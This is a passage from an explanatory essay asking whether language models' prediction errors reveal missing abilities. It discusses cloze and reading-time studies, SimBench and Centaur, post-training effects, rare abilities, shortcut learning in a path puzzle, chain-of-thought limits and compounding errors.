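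This limits what can be inferred from a non-imitative error, one that no plausible human author would make. Dumbledore's return is evidence that GPT-3 gave too much probability to something at one point in one kind of text, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 predicted human writing worse than a person would, and on average GPT-3 did at least as well. Inferring a missing ability requires comparing the model with people at the points where that ability matters. The overall score isn't enough, because those points may be a tiny share of all tokens.

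### Finishing the same sentence

A cloze test comes closer to measuring what people in general would say than a real text does, because a real text records what one author wrote once. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) used 3,085 English sentences with the last word missing, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", in that order. GPT-2's top five were "bee", "swarm", "hive", "black" and "bad".

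The models Jacobs and colleagues tested mostly gave the human answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. The models also ranked the answers differently from people. Pythia-160M, a small model from a family built for research, put people's favourite answer first only 28 percent of the time. Larger Pythia models ranked the answers better, but the correlation between their ranking and the human one stayed below 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that models can't stand in for people in cloze tests.

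Some of this is not failure at the predictive objective. GPT-2's "black" is a poor last word for the sentence but a good next word, because a writer could continue with "black swarm of them". The participants were also completing a sentence for a psychologist, unlike people who write web pages. Jacobs and colleagues themselves suggest that web text may be a poor guide to cloze answers. Cloze probabilities are also rough. With 100 participants, an answer that one person in a thousand would give has less than a one in ten chance of appearing, so the data can't show whether a model is right to give it a small probability.

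*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the same sentences. Larger models generally matched people's answers more closely, but even the best one assigned too little probability to words in the middle of the range of human agreement. When three in four people gave the same word, the model assigned it a probability of about 25 percent. Restricting the comparison to words that people had given didn't remove the shortfall.

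Larger models seem to predict people's answers better partly because they rely less on stock phrases. The researchers counted how often each word follows the four words before it in Wikipedia, and compared these counts with the models' predictions. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the largest. People's answers hardly followed these counts. Larger models also seem to guess words with more suitable meanings, although one of the tests showed almost no change. In that test, the overlap between human and model patterns of similarity was 48.7 percent for a small model and 49.8 percent for the largest. All of these models are much smaller than current ones, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

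### When a mismatch comes from knowing more

Psychologists also find out what people expect by timing them as they read, because readers slow down at words they didn't expect. If a model gives high probability to the words readers expect, then a word's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, should predict how long people take to read it. For years, models with a lower log loss also predicted reading times better.

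Studies from about 2022 onwards, however, found that the better a powerful model predicts text, the worse it predicts reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes these studies and reproduces the pattern on two collections of reading data, one of which tracked people's eyes. As models improve, their predictions of reading times first get better and then get worse. Oh and Linzen's explanation is that recent models can predict words that an average reader can't.

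They attribute this to two kinds of memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model that has retained a vast amount of its training text predicts "Tupelo", while many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A model also has almost perfect access to the earlier words of the text it is processing. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words a probability near one, whereas people predict them less accurately and don't read them as much faster as they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

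Many people stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, or accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearest noun is singular. Language models have much less trouble with the first kind of sentence and make the second kind of mistake less often.

Several experiments support this explanation. Models fit reading times better when they are trained on less text or when researchers deliberately weaken their access to earlier words. Oh and Linzen still call the evidence preliminary, because most of the reading data comes from people reading ordinary articles and stories, without controlled variation in their knowledge or memory. They propose timing people as they read sentences about facts and asking whether they knew those facts.

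In both comparisons, Pythia models above a certain size predict cloze answers better but reading times worse as they get larger. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that filling a blank draws more on meaning and the wider context, whereas reading depends more on which words usually occur together. If so, what a person predicts for a given sentence depends on whether they are reading it or filling in a blank.

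A model can differ from people because it is more able than they are, so a mismatch doesn't always show a limit. Suppose the next word in a text is "Tupelo", and a model gives it a probability of 90 percent where a typical reader would give it 10. The model's loss on that word is 0.1 and the reader's is 2.3. The model imitates the reader poorly, but its prediction is almost as good as possible under the predictive objective. Before treating a mismatch as a missing ability, researchers should check whether the model gave too little probability to what the author wrote, or more than people could have managed.

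### Predicting what people choose

Researchers use data from surveys and behavioural experiments to test whether models can predict what groups of people do. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions answered by people from more than 130 countries. The questions include moral dilemmas, gambles, opinions, personality tests and general knowledge. A model has to predict the share of a group that chose each answer.

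Their score compares the model's prediction with an even split between the options. For a question with human shares $P$, predicted shares $Q$ and an even split $U$, it is essentially

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the shares. Suppose that 80 percent of people would divert a runaway train to save lives, and a model predicts 95 percent. The model is off by 15 points and an even split by 30, so the model scores 50. If people were split 55 to 45 and the model predicted 80 to 20, it would score −400. Hu and colleagues avoid such extremes by dividing by the average distance for the whole dataset instead of the distance for the single question.

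Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored under 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning that an even split would have predicted the answers better. These models date from early 2025 or before, and models have improved a great deal since, so 40.8 is not an upper bound. Within each family, scores generally rose with size. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned more. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes a model too rational to predict people who answer by rules of thumb.

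Among eight models with suitable data, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with performance on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with performance on competition mathematics. Knowing more seems to help models on SimBench, although it worsens their match with reading times. This is probably because SimBench tests how well a model forecasts other people's answers, and a model can use its knowledge to work out what less informed people would say. But reading times depend on what the reader expects, and a model's raw probabilities reflect everything the model knows.

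A model can get the average answer to each question right and still get the relationships between answers wrong. People who hold one political opinion, for example, are more likely to hold certain others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 questions about attitudes. They gave the models demographic traits to play and examined the correlations between answers. The simulated respondents did not reproduce the pattern of beliefs found in real ones.

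### The dispute over Centaur

Another approach is to train a model on human choices directly. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice counted towards the loss, so the resulting model, Centaur, was trained to predict what people would do rather than how the experimenters worded their instructions.

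Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave about 64 percent probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them on a game about magic carpets, having been trained only on the spaceship version.

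These figures all come from predicting a person's next choice from that person's previous choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested what Centaur does when it has to continue from its own previous choices. In one game, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swap halfway through. A program that always repeats the player's last choice predicts most rounds correctly because players seldom switch, but if it played the game itself, it would never change machines.

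Centaur showed a milder version of this problem. It predicted the choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama switched more convincingly. The choices they predicted came from a standard mathematical model of learning, so this part of the experiment doesn't compare Centaur with humans. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, including continuing to apply a rule after it had changed.

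The two teams partly disagree about a third game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the game on its own, it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human score of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine and how this changed with the number of rounds left, and found that it did not reproduce the human pattern. Both findings could be right, because two players can earn similar scores in different ways.

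The gap between predicting and playing also affects how to interpret GPT-3's film summary. GPT-3 and Centaur were both trained on records of what people had done, so neither had direct practice in recovering from its own odd choices. If a model fails only after continuing its own output for some time, the failure is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than the same failure straight after human text.

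Critics have also questioned whether Centaur's predictions show anything about how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that the model is fundamentally weak at understanding instructions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, one researcher said this criticism shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider project. The researcher noted that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its context intact. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025) that his field's goal is understanding, not prediction. Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind.

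*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that comparing outputs alone can give the same rating to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar objection, describing Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. If these objections are right, they also weaken the inference's second premise, that continuing a text as a person would requires the ability the person used. A model might produce the same continuation by a different method, in which case its failures needn't coincide with a lack of that ability either.

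Some of Centaur's mismatches with people point to too much ability rather than too little. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics noted it could recall far more digits than people can. Someone who knew only that Centaur's memory scores differed from people's might have guessed that it remembered less.

### What post-training does to the match

Post-training can make models better or worse at predicting human answers, depending on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and post-training lowered the score on the most divided questions. For a question with two answers, the effect changed from a gain to a loss at a split of about 76 to 24.

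A common form of post-training shows why this might happen. Developers reward the model for replies that human raters like, while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. If $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for a reply and $r(y)$ its reward, the ideal result is

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 60 percent of people would answer "tea" to some question and 40 percent "coffee", and the base model has learned these shares. If the reward for "tea" is higher by $2\beta$, the model's probability for "tea" rises to about 92 percent. The reward has turned a modest majority into near unanimity. That is fine for an assistant that should give the best answer, but it makes the model worse at representing people who disagree.

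Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training adds about 6.5 points to the score by making models follow instructions better, and takes away about 1.7 by making their answers less varied. The comparison on divided questions calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages in words, because each method worked best for that kind of model. Second, when people are evenly divided, a model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly will look accurate. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so the base models may have done well on some divided questions without knowing how people would answer.

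Models were also very bad at predicting answers about conspiracy theories and manipulating other people, often worse than guessing an even split. Hu and colleagues connect this with training that discourages models from expressing such views. Centaur's extra training rewarded it for matching people, and it kept more of the base model's variety. But it scored only 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for Llama with ordinary instruction training. Learning from laboratory experiments evidently didn't make Centaur a good general predictor of survey answers.

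*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), by Tarek Naous and colleagues, found a similar conflict in models that play the user in a conversation. The better a model was as an assistant, the worse it was at playing a user. Researchers often test assistants by having another assistant pretend to be the person asking for help. Real users make typing errors, leave things out and explain what they want a bit at a time, while assistants write complete and well-organised requests. Naous and colleagues trained models specifically to write the user's side, and these behaved more like people. When one of these models played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent.

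A post-trained model that doesn't sound human therefore isn't a test of the predictive objective. The inference's third premise, that training would have made the model use the ability, is plausible for a base model, but post-training may penalise a model for sounding like a human author. An assistant that never makes a typing error, or correctly answers a sum that many people get wrong, differs from human writers because its developers wanted it to. Post-training might have removed the habit of making such mistakes, suppressed it or left it available on request, and the assistant's ordinary replies would look the same in each case.

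A prompt can make a language model much better at passing for a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, from 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. Judges held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. The researchers prompted some programs to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time with this persona and 36 percent of the time without it. For a large Llama model, the figures were 56 and 38 percent.

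GPT-4.5 was the same network in both conditions, so its failure without the persona showed how it behaves when nobody has told it what sort of person to be, not that it was unable to pass for human. The researchers who wrote the prompt deserve some credit for the success because they worked out which manner would convince people, but the model had to be able to keep that manner up.

If a program wrote exactly as people do, the judges could only guess, and they would pick it about half the time. GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent therefore also means that its writing differed from people's. The judges picked it more often because it fitted their idea of a person more closely than many of the real people did. Even a model that passes this test easily may be poor at predicting what the person in the other conversation was going to type.

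## Why training can leave the objective unmet

The third premise is that if a model could have an ability that would improve its predictions, training would have produced that ability and led the model to use it. Training doesn't do this reliably, even for a base model. An ability may matter in too few places for training to produce it, or a prompt may be unlike anything in the training text. Gradient descent may find a shortcut instead, and some tasks need more calculation than the network can do before it has to answer.

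A failure often shows a limit of one training run, which more text or a different training method could remove. Sometimes it shows a limit of a single pass through the network, the calculation that produces one token, and a model can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. It seldom shows a limit of the architecture, which would apply whatever the network's size or training.

### Abilities that seldom matter

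How much an ability lowers the average loss depends on how often it helps and how much it helps each time:

$$\text{reduction in average loss} = f \times s,$$

where $f$ is the share of tokens at which the ability helps and $s$ is the saving at each of them. Savings are easiest to follow in bits, because doubling the probability of the right token saves one bit (0.69 in the natural logarithms used so far). An ability that raises the probability of the right token from 3 to 96 percent, a factor of 32, saves 5 bits. If it does this at one token in a million, it lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits per token.

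The average losses of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models in the previous section differed by 0.36 in natural logarithms, or about 0.52 bits, which is roughly 100,000 times the difference this ability makes. A test text of a million tokens also has a 37 percent chance of containing no case in which the ability helps. So two models can have practically the same average loss even though only one has the ability.

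*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she". Any reader would notice a wrong guess, but guessing adds only one bit to the loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Gwern estimates that rarer errors, such as getting wrong whether a character is alive or dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Dumbledore's return is an error of that sort, so avoiding it would have reduced GPT-3's training loss very little.

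The third premise looks more plausible if one counts cases instead of averaging over tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4's training text at about 10 trillion tokens. Something that happens at one token in a million happens 10 million times in a text of that length. Each case also has a strong effect. Gradient descent pushes up the score of the right token in proportion to the probability that the model failed to give it, so when the model gives the right token a 3 percent probability, the push is 97 percent of the maximum, however rare the case is. But these pushes are infrequent, and the pushes from a million other tokens may move the same internal numbers in other directions.

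Rarity also depends on how broadly one describes the ability. Headmasters who die and reappear are rare in film summaries, but keeping track of who has died also helps predict the text of novels, obituaries, court reports and history books. Training can reinforce a mechanism that works for all of these more often than a separate rule that only helps with film summaries.

Even if the training text has enough cases, training may stop too early. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a tiny network to add numbers that wrap round to zero at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. Its error on the training sums soon fell almost to zero, but its error on new sums stayed high for a long time before it did the same. By then the network had a general method for adding. Someone who tested it before the drop would have found that it had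 memorised the training sums, and might have concluded that it couldn't learn to add.

### The last sliver of loss

Nost raises the possibility that most of the abilities people care about lie in the last small part of the loss above the entropy of text. That part might be so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. He agrees with the enthusiasts for larger models that loss will keep falling as developers add text and computing power, that it could approach the entropy, and that a model at that point would have a large share of all human capabilities. He disagrees about the pace. Someone will build a noticeably smarter model if it takes ten times the computing power, but not if it takes $10^{100}$ times.

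Gwern argues that a model's loss falls more slowly as training goes on, but that each small gain requires more of what people call intelligence. Once the model has learned spelling, grammar and which words go together, the remaining loss comes from harder matters, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or what a dozen schemers at a dinner are up to. He also explains why a network should learn general methods. Memorising works better at first, because the network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a method for addition would take up. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet, and eventually arithmetic becomes the simplest way to predict them all.

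Gwern at first found the argument for scaling too much like a magic trick. Scaling might have required more text than exists, or models might have used all their capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 persuaded him that an affordable amount of scaling would be enough. By the formula he used, GPT-3's loss was about 1.73, and a thousand times more computing power would lower it to about 1.24. He wrote that he didn't know what new abilities this would produce and knew of no one who did.

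Gwern's case rests partly on a human benchmark of about 0.7 bits per character, well below the loss of models at the time. He attributes this gap to understanding that models lack. But Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are probably worse than models at predicting text overall, so there may be no such gap on average, even if people are still better at the few tokens that depend on following the plot.

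Nost replies to the argument about memorising that it could keep working for a very long time. He thinks transformers, the usual design for language models, are good at storing huge numbers of examples in compressed form and poor at calculations such as searching through possibilities. A model could then keep lowering its loss by storing more examples of other people's reasoning, and you couldn't tell from the loss curve that it lacked a general method. He offers this as intuition, and admits that at a large enough scale models would have to learn the general method or stop improving.

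The smooth fall in loss doesn't settle the matter. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes it to the data, in which patterns become rarer according to a power law. In a simple version of this idea, each pattern saves the same number of bits and the $k$-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model that has learned the $n$ most common patterns then has a remaining loss of

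$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

in suitable units. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, halving the remaining loss takes about a thousand times as many patterns. The curve is smooth whatever the patterns are, so it can't reveal whether the next thousand are surnames or steps in a proof.

Models have improved enormously since this exchange, but that doesn't show that Gwern was right on the narrow question. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that developers shifted over the years from scaling network size and training text to scaling training in reasoning and the amount of reasoning before an answer. Some of the new abilities therefore came from something other than a lower loss on human text. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) adds that pre-training only approximates the probabilities of text from the internet. An ability that doesn't help predict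 such text isn't needed to remove the last bit of loss.

Developers can change how often the training text requires an ability. If they train the model further on a collection in which one token in ten requires it, the ability's share of the average loss rises from 0.000005 bits to 0.5 bits. So if a model fails because its training text seldom required an ability, the failure shows a limit of that training run.

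### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

Rarity can also make a model worse at using an ability it partly has. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a system trained to predict internet text would do better on tasks that are common in that text and on answers that are probable as text. They expected this even when a rule determines the single right answer, so that its probability should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks.

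One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13 percent when it was improbable. When reversing a list of words, it succeeded 97 percent of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53 percent if it wasn't.

The choice of task made a similar difference. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is more than 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from the 12-place one. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply by 7/5 and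 add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model can favour a wrong word because it is more likely in the sentence. Suppose the model decodes the coded letters imperfectly, so they favour the right word over a similar one by only 20 to 1. If both words are equally likely in the sentence, the right one gets a probability of 20/21, or 95 percent. If the wrong word is 100 times as likely there, the right one gets 20/120, or 17 percent, even though the model has decoded the letters equally well.

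This habit isn't clearly a fault under the predictive objective. Most coded messages on the internet presumably contain ordinary sentences, so a model that can't decode reliably should lean towards ordinary sentences. Exact decoding would still predict better, and GPT-4's errors on improbable messages show that it didn't decode exactly. No single figure describes how well GPT-4 decodes, because it got 51 percent of probable messages right but only 13 percent of improbable ones.

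In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's result on probable messages, but probability still had a large effect.

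In the first tests of o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to show it, so they made two of them harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", it did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Sometimes the tasks differed only in how many tokens o1 used. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

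Since o1 did so much better on the rare tasks, most of GPT-4's trouble with them came from its training or from answering without working through the steps. The bias towards probable answers may be more persistent. McCoy and colleagues expect it in any system optimised for statistical prediction, and think a chain of thought could add to it if the model tends to produce reasoning that leads to a plausible-sounding answer. If they are right, the bias is a feature of this kind of model, but it doesn't set an upper bound on accuracy, which rose a great deal between GPT-4 and o1 while the bias remained. They also suggest avoiding the bias by letting the model run ordinary computer code for such tasks. The o1 preview dates from September 2024, so its scores don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

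### Prompts unlike the training text

The log loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the text, so a context that never occurs doesn't count at all. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the consequences with a very simple language. Its strings, such as "aabb", contain only a's and b's and obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b.

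The researchers trained a transformer on such strings and then gave it prompts like "abaa", which break the rule about order. The model can still obey the rule about numbers by continuing with "bb". But no string in the language begins with "abaa", so a model that writes "bb" and a model that writes nonsense have the same loss, even on unlimited test text. Averaged over 20 training runs, the trained model obeyed the rule about numbers on 43.7 percent of such prompts, while an untrained model never did.

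Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, adding helpful data for one and misleading data for the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on the language but differed widely in how often they followed the rule on the odd prompts, so the loss can't explain why the original model followed it as often as it did. The researchers attribute that to the model's inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

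Almost anything can turn up in real text, so few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. But a tiny probability is nearly as bad, as the rarity formula shows. If an odd kind of prompt begins one text in a billion, and a model does 1,000 bits worse than it should on each of them, its average loss rises by only a millionth of a bit per text. Reizinger and colleagues prove something similar about in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Such prompts string together unrelated examples, and the longer they are, the less they resemble ordinary documents. In a simplified model of text, they show that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to perfect and still get the answer wrong on long enough prompts of this kind.

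The proof shows only that such predictors exist. Actual language models learn from examples in the prompt, so training evidently tends to find better solutions than the loss alone guarantees. This complicates the inference, because how well a model meets its objective doesn't determine whether it will succeed or fail on an unfamiliar prompt.

The first premise is also doubtful here, because "what a human would say here" may have no definite meaning if no human text ever reaches that point. It would be a mistake to count such a failure as a limit of this kind of model, because Reizinger and colleagues changed the behaviour with a little extra data and without changing the design. Text that a model has written itself, such as the start of GPT-3's plot summary, can become an unfamiliar prompt in the same way.

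### A shortcut that training teaches

A network may not learn an ability even when that ability would help in every training example. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a path-finding puzzle. The puzzle uses a map with a starting point in the middle and several separate paths leading outwards. The prompt lists all the links between neighbouring points in random order, then names the start and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write down the points from start to goal.

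The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from the goal. Only one link leads to each point, so a solver can trace the path back to the start and then write it out in forward order. A model that did this internally before writing its first token would solve every puzzle.

During training, however, the model predicts each point on the path from the correct earlier points rather than from its own predictions, a procedure called teacher forcing. To predict the third point, it only has to find the link that begins at the second, so it can get nearly the whole path right without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

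The cheat doesn't work for the first step away from the start, because several links begin there and the model has to plan to find the right one. But once the model has learned the cheat, it can predict the later points without planning, so it has to learn the whole method from the first step alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the first step wasn't enough. A model that can't plan can only guess which of five paths to take, so it gets the first step right one time in five.

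Rarity can't explain this failure, because guessing among five paths adds $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, to the loss on every puzzle, and the training text contains only puzzles. The test puzzles were also exactly the kind the models had trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the same failure in a transformer and in Mamba, a network with a different design.

Their remedy hides the correct points during training, so the model has to predict the whole path from the map alone. Other researchers had developed this "teacherless" method to make models generate text faster. The model can no longer use the cheat, so every point on the path can now help train it to plan. This solved the problem in some settings but not all. Alternatively, writing the path backwards from the goal would make every step a simple lookup.

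This is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. The objective rewarded the ability, and a network could learn it through teacherless training, but ordinary training didn't produce it. The failure was a limit of the training method, as one would expect from the survey of alternatives to next-token prediction.

It is less clear how often training on ordinary text causes this failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan think that writing stories could be similar. A novelist who knows the ending plants a clue in the first chapter. A model trained on the novel sees that clue when it predicts the ending, so it may learn to follow clues without learning to plant them. But human writing, unlike the puzzle, includes outlines, explanations and many easier problems of the same type, any of which might teach planning gradually.

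### A fixed amount of calculation per token

A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. Each layer can use only what the layers before it have computed. When GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, it had to start writing the answer straight away. A person would first work out 1241 × 100 = 124,100, 1241 × 20 = 24,820 and 1241 × 3 = 3,723, then add them up to get 152,643.

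A chain of thought lets a model store intermediate results in the text and use them as input on later passes. The model also gets another run through all its layers for every token it writes.

Proofs show that a transformer can solve in a single pass only problems that circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that this rules out tasks such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a slightly modified transformer can do all tasks of this type if it can write intermediate tokens in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power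 of that length.

These proofs concern what a network could do with the right weights, which training may not find. They establish a limit on this kind of model, but only when it answers without writing out intermediate steps. They also don't explain Dumbledore's return, since noticing an earlier death only requires looking back through the text.

Pre-training gives a model no chance to use a chain of thought where the human author didn't write one. If a web page gives the answer right after "1241 × 123 =", the model has to predict it immediately and can't lower its loss by writing out working first. A base model might therefore be able to do the multiplication in steps and still fail the prediction. The third premise assumes that training would make the model use such an ability where it would otherwise fail, but training can't do that here.

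In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's model PaLM on some of the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One task, Web of Lies, asks whether the last person in a chain of people is telling the truth. For example, Ann tells the truth, Bob says that Ann lies, and Cal says that Bob lies. (Cal is telling the truth.)

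When PaLM had to answer directly, it scored about 50 percent at every size, no better than chance. With prompts that showed how to reason step by step, scores rose with model size, from about 45 percent for the smallest model to nearly 100 percent for the largest. The flat scores therefore reflected a limit of answering without working through the steps, though on their own they might have suggested that language models can't do the task and that larger ones wouldn't help. The smallest model gained nothing from writing out its reasoning, because extra steps help only if the network can do each one.

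### How errors multiply

A model has more opportunities to go wrong in a longer chain of steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. In a comment on nost's post, janus worked this out for a task of 100 tokens. At 90 percent reliability per token, the model almost never succeeds. At 99 percent it succeeds about one time in three, and at 99.9 percent about nine times in ten.

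Failure on a long task is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to succeeding. The model that gets 99 steps in 100 right and still fails most of the time needs only a small improvement in each step to become reliable. In experiments with mathematical problems, janus and collaborators found that larger models were much better at solving a problem in several steps, while accuracy at answering in a single step rose more gradually. Nost thought the same effect might explain why GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly with size, if the network carries out the steps of a sum in successive layers.

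The calculation is too pessimistic for most writing. As nost pointed out in his reply, an odd word choice makes a text slightly worse without ruining it, so the quality of prose improves smoothly as models grow. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the argument explicitly assumes that only one answer is correct. They calculate that with an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 200-token answer has an 86 percent chance of containing an error. Many of those errors would be harmless in an essay, but a single wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication problem wrong.

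The calculation also assumes that the model can't correct itself. Now let it check each step, catch a share $c$ of its errors and redo any step that fails the check. If it never rejects a correct step, the probability that an accepted step is right becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

A check that catches 90 percent of errors cuts the error rate to roughly a tenth, which makes a great difference over 100 steps.

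| Reliability of one step | Success over 100 steps without checking | Success if checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 33% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

Even at 90 percent reliability, the model needs only about 110 attempts for the 100 steps, not counting the checks. The quality of the checks matters much more. If they catch only half the errors, the success rate at 90 percent reliability falls from 33 percent to 0.4 percent. A model may also repeat its mistake when it checks a step, just as someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will approve that answer every time. Checking helps most when it is easier than solving, or when the model can use a check that doesn't depend on its own judgement, such as a program that runs its code.

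Nost similarly describes one part of his mind as babbling in his voice and another part, a critic, as rejecting most of the babble. GPT-3 had no critic to reject a bad line of argument. A model that reasons before it answers can discard a mistaken step and start again, so early errors needn't reach the final answer. When a model fails a long task in one uncorrected attempt, the network may therefore still be capable of the task.

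Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking can't make up for a model's failure to learn to predict the right step, as in the path puzzle. That claim may be too strong for this puzzle. A program could make the model try each first step in turn, follow each path to its end and keep the one that reaches the goal. It would need at most five attempts on a map with five paths, but the program would be doing the planning that the model hadn't learned.

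## Abilities that a wrong answer does not reveal

Nost imagines five students who each get half the questions on a mathematics test wrong, for different reasons:

- One knows the methods for half the questions and has no idea how to do the rest.
- One can do every question but gets tired or distracted partway through.
- One can do every question but fails half of them at random, in a way that nobody can predict or explain.
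- One can do every question but is sensitive to wording, and fails some that say "solve for X" but would have passed if they had said "find X".
- One is playing a character instead of showing what they know. The character's skill is undecided at the start, so after one stray mistake the student keeps making it, as the character would.

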